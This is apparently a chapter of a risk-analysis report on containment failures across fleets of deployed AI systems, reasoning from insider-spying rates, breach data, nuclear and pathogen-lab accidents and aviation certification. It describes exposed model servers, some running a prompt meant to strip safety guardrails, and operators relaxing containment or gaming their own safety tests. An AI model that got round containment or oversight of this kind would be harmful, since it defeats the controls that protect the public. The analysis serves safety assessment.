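### How often people with clearances spy

Malicious insiders are far rarer than people who click on phishing emails. Some of the best records concern Americans who spied while holding a security clearance (official permission to see classified information). *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage-related offences, based on public sources. Of the 74 who began in the 1980s, 50 held a clearance at the time, as did 37 of the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015.

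Calculating a rate also requires the number of people who held clearances. *Information and Personnel Security*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, gives 3.7 million for the end of 1985 and 3.2 million for the end of 1987. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy, cites an estimate of 4.2 million for 1983. The total was about 3.2 million in 1993, according to the group's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to its *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* (2014). Reasonable averages are 3.7 million for the 1980s and 4 million for the later period.

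If each of 5,000 operators has 20 staff with privileged access, the fleet depends on 100,000 people. The table applies the fleet-risk formula to them.

| Period | Clearance holders who began spying | Rate per person-year | Chance of at least one new insider a year among 100,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 1 in 740,000 | 13% |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 1 in 2.8 million | 3.5% |

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such insider rises to 74% at the earlier rate and 30% at the later one. If every such insider caused a containment failure, they would add 0.04 to 0.14 expected failures a year to the 0.5 in the opening example.

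These rates include only known cases. Cuban intelligence recruited the American official Marta Velazquez in 1983, but her case became public only in 2013. Some people who began spying after 2000 may still be unknown, so the fall between the two periods may be smaller than it appears. If only half of all cases are known, the yearly chances become 24% and 6.9%. If only a tenth are known, they become 74% and 30%.

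Many clearance holders also never see a secret. In 2013, only 60% of those eligible for access had it, and ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance* (2021) puts the 2019 figure at 2.9 million out of 4.2 million. Counting only people with access would raise the rates by roughly half. On the other hand, a quarter of the offenders in the later group were caught before they passed anything on, and a retailer's customer-service agent is a less tempting target than a military secret. But the government vets clearance holders, while many AI operators do little vetting. The rates are therefore a rough guide to serious, organised betrayal, which is only a small part of deliberate failure.

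### Why a share of breaches is not a rate per person

Insiders look much more common in commercial breach data. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, internal actors appear in 12% of about 22,000 breaches, but many of these cases are mistakes. Deliberate misuse of access makes up just under 4%.

That 4% is a share of breaches, so it doesn't measure how likely any one employee is to misuse access. Suppose a set of 1,000 breaches includes 40 caused by misuse. If attacks by outsiders double and employees behave as before, the share caused by misuse falls from 4% to about 2%. The share in Verizon's data fell by about half in two years, and Verizon attributes some of the change to differences in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect insiders. Calculating a rate per person would require the number of employees at all the contributing organisations, including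 those that had no breach.

Cost surveys also don't measure how often breaches happen. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports an average cost per breach, and the figure comes from IBM, which sells security products and so gains when customers worry about breaches.

In Verizon's data, convenience was a motive in 60% of misuse breaches, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Most deliberate breaches in these data therefore came from people who knew they were breaking a rule but probably meant no harm.

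Verizon also reports that, across almost 270,000 work computers, about 1 employee in 500 had opened material that could expose them to blackmail, such as extremist content. At that rate, 100,000 privileged staff would include about 200 such people. The figure comes from NetClean, a firm whose software finds this kind of material. It does not measure how many people have been blackmailed.

Some outsiders gain insider access by getting hired. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* describes a North Korean campaign that used around 15,000 stolen identities to pass technical interviews for remote jobs. Background checks offer little protection against this because they examine the person whose identity was stolen.

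### Lessons from nuclear sites

Bunn and Sagan wrote for managers of nuclear facilities, where insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

Organisations that think of their staff as a carefully selected elite tend to assume that insider threats exist only elsewhere. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, after she had rejected advice to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. Background checks can't rule out insider threats, because people change after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Guards need to be monitored too, since in one database they committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear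 sites.

Organisations also ignore warnings. In one study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. But many harmless people also worry their colleagues, so warning signs are less useful than this figure suggests. Suppose 5% of staff worry a supervisor or colleague in a given year, and saboteurs are as rare as the spies of the 1980s. Someone in that 5% would then have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being a saboteur. An operator can reasonably review that person's access, but it can't identify saboteurs from these signs.

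Other lessons apply directly to operators who find safeguards a nuisance. Every employee at a Russian institute knew that staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors on Thursdays, when work in the next building triggered it. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, a new system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and guards stopped checking them. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs.

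Years earlier, managers at the same site had told guards in advance which buildings a security exercise would target. The guards' scores had helped their employer earn $2.2 million in bonuses. An AI operator that runs its own safety tests and loses business if it fails them has a similar incentive to cheat.

Bunn and Sagan advise managers to drop pointless rules, since people who ignore one rule get used to ignoring others. They also recommend several layers of protection and preparation in case prevention fails. The year before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese officials discouraged a prefecture from holding a drill for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake because it might alarm residents, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead.

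### How much a two-person rule helps

A common defence against insiders is to require two authorised people for any dangerous action. If each person has a 1 in 740,000 chance of turning in a given year and the two are independent, both turn in the same year about once in 550 billion years. But a correlation of 0.001 between them, which is too small to measure, makes this about 740 times as likely. When each person is very unlikely to turn, nearly all the remaining risk comes from whatever makes the two likely to turn together.

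Insiders sometimes work together. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Coercion can also defeat a two-person rule, even when both people are loyal. At the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004, two managers had to open the vault together, so the thieves took both men's families hostage and stole £26 million.

Let q be the share of would-be insiders who get a second authorised person's approval. The table applies the 1980s rate to 5,000 operators, each with 20 privileged staff, any two of whom can approve an action.

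| Arrangement | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|
| No two-person rule | 13% |
| Rule, with staff who turn independently | 1 in 580,000 |
| Rule, q = 1% | 0.14% |
| Rule, q = 10% | 1.3% |
| Rule, q = 50% | 6.5% |

A q of 10% is a natural starting point, but the database is not enough to establish it. Most of those criminals may never have needed an accomplice. If a rule had required one, some would have looked for one and others would have given up. A second person who approves requests without reading them has the same effect as an accomplice. If that happens half the time, q is at least 50% and the rule at most halves the risk.

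The rule is still worth having, since even a tenfold reduction is large, but its value to the fleet depends on how many operators keep it. If q is 10% and a fifth of operators drop the rule, the yearly risk rises from 1.3% to 3.7%, and those operators account for about 70% of the total.

### When the operator decides to relax containment

A two-person rule restrains employees, but an organisation's managers can abolish it. They may do so with good intentions, because they believe its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when many organisations can each take such an action on their own judgment, it happens more often than it should, even if all of them care only about the common good, because the most optimistic one determines the outcome for everybody.

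Suppose several operators each consider publishing a ready-made setup that lets a popular agent run without human approval. Once one of them publishes it, anyone can use it. Publishing it would do a net harm of 1 unit, but nobody knows this. Each operator's estimate is right on average, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 1 unit. Each operator publishes if it estimates a net benefit above zero, which happens 16% of the time.

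| Operators able to publish | True harm of 1 unit | True harm of 2 units | True harm of 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

With 5,000 operators, the most optimistic one overestimates the benefit by about 3.7 units on average, so at least one operator will support even a plainly bad idea. Real operators are also not purely altruistic. Relaxing a safeguard saves them time and money, while much of the harm may fall on others, so they do it even more often.

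The unilateralist's curse is weaker when each operator can relax only its own containment. In the example with a harm of 1 unit, about 800 of 5,000 operators would relax theirs. The total harm then depends on how many do so, unless a single failure is enough to cause most of it.

### Caution, consensus and their costs

The argument assumes that operators take their own estimates at face value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. An experienced bidder allows for this by bidding less. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to all agents, since rational ones can allow for their own fallibility.

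In the example, such caution works well. If 20 operators publish only when they estimate a benefit of more than 2 units, the chance that someone publishes the harmful setup falls from 97% to 2.7%. Under the same rule, if the setup had a true benefit of 1 unit, there would still be a 97% chance that someone publishes it. But all 20 operators have to follow the rule. If one goes back to publishing whenever its estimate is above zero, the chance that someone publishes the harmful setup rises to 18%.

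Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. Its strictest form, unanimous consent, would block many beneficial changes. If a change had a true benefit of 1 unit, 5 operators would all approve it 42% of the time, and 20 operators only 3% of the time. Among thousands of operators, the most pessimistic one would block almost everything. A majority vote of 21 operators whose errors are independent would reach the right decision more than 99.9% of the time. Majority voting has less of an advantage if the operators all rely on the same misleading information.

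*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without society's consent has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to demand consensus for every new use of AI. It is less persuasive for irreversible changes, because a failure would be permanent, whereas a successful experiment can still spread later. The argument for conformity also doesn't require operators to seek permission to tighten their own containment, since being too strict mostly harms the operator.

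### Unapproved AI at work

An operator's decisions cover only the deployments it knows about. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) says that 45% of employees use AI on work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. Of all employees who use AI on work devices, 67% use accounts that do not belong to their employer.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the whole 45% as unapproved use, but the report's figure also includes approved tools. If regular users are as likely as others to use private accounts, about 30% of employees regularly use AI outside their employer's accounts. An operator with 20 typical employees would have about six such employees. People with privileged access may be more careful than average, or more enthusiastic about new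 tools.

Most of this use is probably ordinary chat, where the main danger is a leak of confidential data. Source code is what employees most often send to outside AI services in breach of company policy. The risk to containment comes from tools that can reach other systems. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI browser extensions, and some of these extensions can read internal websites.

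A few hidden agents can account for most of an organisation's failure rate. Suppose an operator has one approved agent with a yearly failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and employees have connected three hidden ones, each with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The organisation's total is 31 in 10,000, which is 31 times what its managers believe. Tightening the approved agent's containment would barely change this total, and could increase it if the restrictions led more employees to use their own tools.

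## How much operators differ in competence

In the invented fleet of 5,000 operators, the worst 1% accounted for about half of the expected failures. Real fleets may be more or less unequal. Nobody has measured containment failure rates for individual operators, so the evidence has to come from carelessness that outsiders can observe and from other industries that contain dangerous things.

### Model servers open to the internet

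Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. An operator who wants to reach it from elsewhere has to change a setting, and that one change can open it to the whole internet. For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to scan for such servers over 293 days. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

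An open server lets strangers use the model, often without a password. This suggests that the operator, who also chose the model's tools and permissions, misunderstood the setting or did not care, though it is not in itself a containment failure. Just over 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calls, but some of their operators may never have connected any tools. At least 201 servers, about 1 in 870, used a standard prompt meant to remove the model's safety guardrails. The true number is probably higher because the scanners could not see every prompt.

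Some servers stayed open far longer than others. The scanners saw 13% of them more than 100 times each, and these accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. Another 36% appeared only once and contributed less than 1%. If every open server is equally likely to fail on any given day, the 13% seen most often carry about three-quarters of the risk. The invented fleet is even more unequal, with 95% of expected failures coming from the worst 10% of operators. But sightings measure only how long a server was open, not how well it was run in other respects or how dangerous its permissions were.

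The total of 175,108 servers covers the whole period. Sightings averaged about 24,700 a day, so if the scanners checked each server roughly once a day, a one-day scan would find only about a seventh of the total. The 23,000 most persistent servers averaged about 240 sightings each, which fits a check on most days. One-off scans can therefore produce much lower counts of the same population, especially if they cover fewer networks or count only servers that answer a test question. There are probably also fewer than 175,108 operators, because more than half of the servers were on telecom networks that include home internet connections, where a machine's address can change and make it look like a new server.

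An internet scan cannot count the Ollama servers that are not open, so the share that are open is unknown. It is about one in ten if 250,000 servers are running on a typical day, but one in 200 if 5 million are. The study therefore shows that tens of thousands of operators leave their servers open, but not whether those operators are typical. The number of open servers matters more than their share to a criminal who needs only one weak target.

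These operators would also be hard to help, because outsiders often cannot tell who runs a server even when they can see it. SentinelLABS could not classify the network of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. The servers also run similar models, so one flaw could affect many weak operators at once. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers counted, and 48% of servers used the same compressed format.

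### Fixing known security flaws

The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Organisations have every reason to fix these first, but CyberScoop reports that only 26% of the listed flaws were fully fixed in Verizon's 2026 figures, which cover more than 13,000 organisations. That was down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only flaws that organisations eventually fixed, since most remained at least partly open.

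Workload is another explanation besides negligence. The typical organisation had more listed flaws to fix than in the previous year. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed an analysis of more than a billion repair records to Verizon's report.

None of these figures shows how much organisations differ. Every organisation could be fixing about a quarter of its flaws, or a quarter of organisations could be fixing all of theirs and the rest none. A median also does not reflect how slow the slowest organisations are. If 90% of operators fix a flaw in 43 days and the other 10% leave it open all year, the median is still 43 days, but the slowest 10% account for nearly half of the total time the flaw is open across all operators. The headline figures also do not separate organisations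 by size or sector, so they do not show whether the slow ones are mainly small firms.

According to a summary by Passwork, a company that sells password software, even the best organisations fix at most 30% to 40% of listed flaws within the first week, a ceiling that has barely moved in three years. The best therefore still have at least 60% of the flaws open after a week, and the worst have at most 100%, so they differ by a factor of 1.7 at most. The gap can become much wider over the following months as careful organisations close their remaining flaws and careless ones do not. Being careful therefore gives an operator little protection from an attacker who strikes within days, but may give it a lot from one who arrives half a year later.

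### Accidents in pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have trained staff, and many have decades of experience with safety rules and inspections. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues) counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. The newer review drew on 250 reports and the older one on 94, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that infections surged after 2021.

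Both counts are probably too low, since few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. Calculating failure rates from them would also require the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 51 laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest, in 2023. The number at level 3 is unknown but at least in the thousands.

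The measured failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Of the 639 releases of dangerous pathogens or toxins that American laboratories reported from 2004 to 2010, only 11 involved an infection, and none led to a death or further spread (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*). A government document published by the activist group Judicial Watch (2022) lists 158 releases for 2020, one of which made a worker ill. For that year, a failure rate based on releases would be 158 times one based on illness.

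A few laboratories can account for most of the serious accidents. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes six documented escapes of the first SARS virus from high-containment laboratories. One was in Singapore, one in Taipei, and four at the same laboratory in Beijing. If ten equally safe laboratories had been handling the virus and the escapes were independent, four or more of the six would come from a single laboratory only about 1.3% of the time. The Beijing laboratory may have been unusually unsafe, or its four cases may have shared a cause, in which case they should count as one event.

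In Singapore, a student caught SARS while working with contaminated samples of a different virus. Investigators found poor record-keeping, missing or defective equipment and insufficient training. Those are signs of a weak operator, but experienced people have accidents too. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, most of them in highly educated people with years of experience. Experienced staff may do more of the risky work, so this does not show that experience is useless. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* links 69% of the incidents in Blacksell and colleagues' review to mistakes in following procedures.

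### The dispute over one exceptional laboratory

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and some other viruses more transmissible or more harmful. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with a calculation based on average laboratories.

American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens recorded four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The true rate for level 3 is probably higher, because the laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying that by the infection rate gave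 a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill between millions and more than a billion people.

Even this average depends heavily on the source. At one US government institute, three infections occurred in 634,500 hours of level 3 work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker each year. The four infections in the national data amount to 0.006% a year for each person with access, about 165 times lower. The periods differ, and many people with access may rarely have entered a laboratory.

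Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that no average could describe a laboratory like the one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where he did such experiments. Staff there handle the virus through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and work in pairs when handling animals. They are vaccinated against the virus and receive antiviral drugs after any possible exposure. Fouchier estimated that an infection would occur there less than once in a million years, a rate about 2,000 times lower than the 0.2% average.

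| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Risk divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses | 4 | None on record, treated as fewer than one |
| Count 10 people with access, not the average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% effectiveness in earlier studies |

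Fouchier also divided the chance of further spread by 20,000, mainly because treated workers would shed less virus and go into quarantine. An infection would then spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, rejected most of these steps. They called the factor of 10 "arbitrary" and argued that zero recorded infections do not justify a limit of one, and that the denominator included years of work on bacteria. Vaccines and drugs already protected many workers in average laboratories, so crediting them in full counted the same benefit twice. They also estimated that vaccination and drugs reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, rather than the 100 Fouchier had assumed, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

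Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the same formula as for AI deployments to calculate the chance that at least one infection would reach the community from an assumed fleet of 30 laboratories working for ten years. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answered that "just over a handful" of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions. The table therefore adds a fleet of six.

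| Yearly rate per laboratory | 1 laboratory, 10 years | 6 laboratories, 10 years | 30 laboratories, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (average) | 2.0% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.02% (Klotz's guess for a stricter laboratory) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% (Fouchier's estimate) | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.03% |

The risk depends much less on the number of laboratories than on the rate of release at each one. Cutting the number from 30 to six lowers the risk by a factor of four or five, while moving from the average rate to Fouchier's lowers it by a factor of more than 1,000. According to Cohen and colleagues, 14 laboratories were doing this kind of work on bird flu by 2017, which is between those two numbers. They cite a later estimate by Klotz of a 0.3% chance of release per laboratory each year, and a 15.8% chance of at least one release across all the laboratories within five years. The formula gives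 19% for 14 laboratories at that rate, and the difference may come from rounding in the published rate.

A single ordinary laboratory could also account for nearly all of the group's risk. If 29 of the 30 matched Fouchier's estimate and one had the average rate, the ten-year risk would be 2%, almost 70 times as high as if all 30 matched the estimate.

Fouchier later accepted that the factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures could not prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in American research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%, which is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's position. Even the low end is more than 60,000 times the chance for ten laboratories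 at Fouchier's rates. But the underlying data are thin, and in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of the firm's researchers, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on laboratory safety.

### When an operator can claim a better rate

Fouchier was right that the average is a poor estimate for a laboratory with much better equipment, but it is hard to show how much better such a laboratory is.

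An operator's record without failures is rarely long enough to show that it is safer than average. If the true yearly failure rate is r, the chance of N years without a failure is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. An operator with no failures in N years can therefore be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/N. A laboratory would need 1,500 years without an infection to show that it was safer than the 0.2% average, and 3 million years to support Fouchier's figure. Fouchier cited a decade of transmission studies with no recorded infections. If six laboratories did that work, their 60 laboratory-years are compatible with a rate as high as 5% a year, or 25 times the average.

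An AI operator would need 30,000 deployment-years without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 a year. It would also have to detect any failures that occurred. High-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers without symptoms, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so some infections could go unnoticed. Counting runs instead of years is more practical, because a busy deployment can complete 30,000 runs. If none failed, that would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 *per run*, provided the runs were independent and resembled real use.

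Without a long enough record, an operator has to base the claim on its safeguards. It should count only protection that the average does not already include. For example, if the average comes from deployments with the supplier's filter switched on, an operator cannot lower its risk estimate further for using the same filter.

Accidents that bypass the safeguards also limit how much safer than average an operator can be. If a share u of ordinary accidents would bypass them, even perfect safeguards make an operator at most 1/u times safer. If u is 1%, the limit is 100 times, and a 2,000-fold improvement requires u to be below 1 in 2,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff took dangerous material out of containment, believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. Fouchier correctly replied that these accidents had infected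 nobody, but an airtight cabinet would not have prevented them. Anthropic's July incidents were similar because its staff believed the test machines were offline.

The safety argument itself may be wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite Ord and colleagues, who recommend allowing for this whenever a calculation gives an extremely low probability. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the laboratory is only as safe as average, the estimated yearly risk of an infection rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 48,000, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of error. More modest claims are much easier to defend, because the same doubt raises the estimate for a laboratory that claims to be ten times safer than average by only 9%.

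Being safer than average may not be much of an achievement, because a few very bad operators can raise the average risk above that of most others. In the invented fleet of 5,000, nine in ten operators are about 20 times safer than the average, but fleet risk is still 63%.

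## What it takes to guarantee the safety of a whole fleet

If failures are independent, keeping the fleet risk of 5,000 equal deployments at or below 1% a year requires the failure rate of about 1 in 500,000 mentioned earlier. This limit comes from running the fleet-risk formula backwards:

allowed rate = −ln(1 − 0.01) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 2 in a million per deployment-year

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every operator in the opening example would have to become 50 times safer to meet this target, and someone would have to show that they had.

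### Dividing the allowance among operators

The numerator, about 0.01, is the expected number of failures allowed per year across the whole fleet. As the fleet grows, that allowance is split among more deployments.

| Deployments in the fleet | Allowed yearly rate for a 1% fleet risk per year | Allowed yearly rate for a 1% fleet risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
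| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Each operator's limit gets lower as more organisations join the fleet, so an operator that meets its limit this year can exceed next year's without changing anything. Busy deployments also face a stricter standard per run. If the limit is a 2 in a million chance of failure per year, a deployment that makes 100 runs a year can fail once in 50 million runs, while one that makes 100,000 can fail only once in 50 billion.

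Operators don't all need the same limit. The uneven fleet described earlier had 4,500 operators with a yearly failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 450 at 1 in 1,000 and 50 at 1 in 100. Its expected failures would have to fall about 100-fold, from 0.995 to 0.01 a year. A regulator could ask every operator to cut its own rate by that factor, which would leave the worst 50 at about 1 in 10,000 and the best at about 1 in 10 million. Or it could set a single limit of 1 in 500,000, which would require the best operators to improve 5-fold, the middle group 500-fold and the worst 5,000-fold.

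If a tenfold improvement takes the same effort for any operator, meeting the single limit takes the equivalent of about 4,500 tenfold improvements across the fleet, compared with about 10,000 when everyone improves by the same factor. The total is lower mainly because the best operators have to improve less.

But some weak operators may be unable to reach the common limit at a reasonable cost. A regulator could give them a looser limit and tighten everyone else's. If the worst 50 can only reduce their risk to 1 in 10,000, they use half the allowance, and the other 4,950 must each reach about 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000, the worst 50 would use five times the whole allowance, and the other operators could not make up for it however much they reduced their own risk.

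The fleet's risk allowance has to cover shared causes of failure as well as each operator's own mistakes. If the allowance is a 1% chance of failure per year across the fleet, a flaw in a common component with a 0.5% annual chance of causing failures uses up half of it.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators started from an overall accident rate and worked down to individual faults. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the calculation to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that system failures of all kinds should together cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

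Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft at once, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and gave each a hundredth of the allowance. This set a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each condition, which American and European authorities both adopted and still use. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) brought the agency's rules on such analyses closer to Europe's.

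The FAA requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not expected during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. For a large fleet, the numerical limit of one per billion flight hours is less strict than this definition. Suppose 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 432 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 35% chance of occurring at least once. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about 43 accidents.

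The FAA requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. It does not accept a calculation alone as proof, and a calculated rate below one in a billion does not excuse a condition that experience shows can occur. The FAA does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the 1970s because they have worked well in service alongside these other rules. A comparable single-failure rule for AI would require that no single mistake, such as a wrong network setting, could lead to a containment failure.

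### The estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after flight-control software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, and by 3 December it had estimated the risk to the whole fleet if Boeing never fixed the software.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA's estimate assumed that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have a lifetime of 30 years and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, expected by July 2019. FlightGlobal reported that the agency's head later said the analysis had helped determine how quickly the FAA should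 require the fix. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

If every aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one per 9,600 aircraft-years, nearly the same rate as in the opening example. At 3,000 hours a year, that is about 35 times the limit of one in a billion flight hours. But fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, so the immediate risk looked small. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash between 3 December and 10 March was only about 1%.

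On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines plane became the second 737 MAX to crash. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model three days after the second.

The 1% estimate was probably too low, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail to respond. The House Transportation Committee thought it far too optimistic to assume that only 1 in 100 crews would fail, because one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator test and had called the result catastrophic. If half would have failed, the same calculation gives 750 crashes over the fleet's lifetime and a 37% chance of one in those three months. In its current guidance, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. An AI operator that relies on a person to approve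 risky actions has the same difficulty estimating how often that person will make a mistake.

The estimate also seems to have had little influence at the top of the FAA. The agency's head of aviation safety told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the agency declined to say who else had known. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement for AI that would make such a number harder to ignore. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with thresholds set in advance.

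### How long a clean record has to be

Demonstrating the target of 2 in a million with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million failure-free deployment-years, by the same 3/n limit that applied to laboratories. The fleet of 5,000 would need 300 years to accumulate them. A larger fleet accumulates deployment-years faster, but the failure rate allowed per deployment falls in the same proportion, so the wait is 300 years whatever the fleet's size. A single failure in that time would extend it to about 470 years.

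The test is also hard to pass. A fleet whose true failure rate was exactly the target of 2 in a million would have a 95% chance of at least one failure during those 300 years. To have a 95% chance of no failures, its true rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the target.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered the failure rates aviation demands. Showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years of testing even with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

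They also examined two possible shortcuts. One uses the rate at which testers find and fix bugs to predict how reliable the software will become, but the prediction needs an impractical amount of testing when the target is so demanding. The other combines several separately written programs, each moderately reliable. This works if the programs fail independently, but experiments such as Knight and Leveson's contradict that assumption. Measuring a very small chance of joint failure also takes as long as measuring the failure rate of one very reliable program.

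Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made a similar argument using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor initially considers all rates equally plausible, then after a time t without failures

chance of surviving a further time s = t ÷ (t + s)

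A system that has run for ten years without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another ten without one. An AI fleet would need 99 years without a failure to have a 99% chance of getting through the next year without one. That is less than the 300 years needed for 95% confidence that the underlying failure rate meets the target, because the assessor only needs a good prediction for one year.

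### Evidence besides testing

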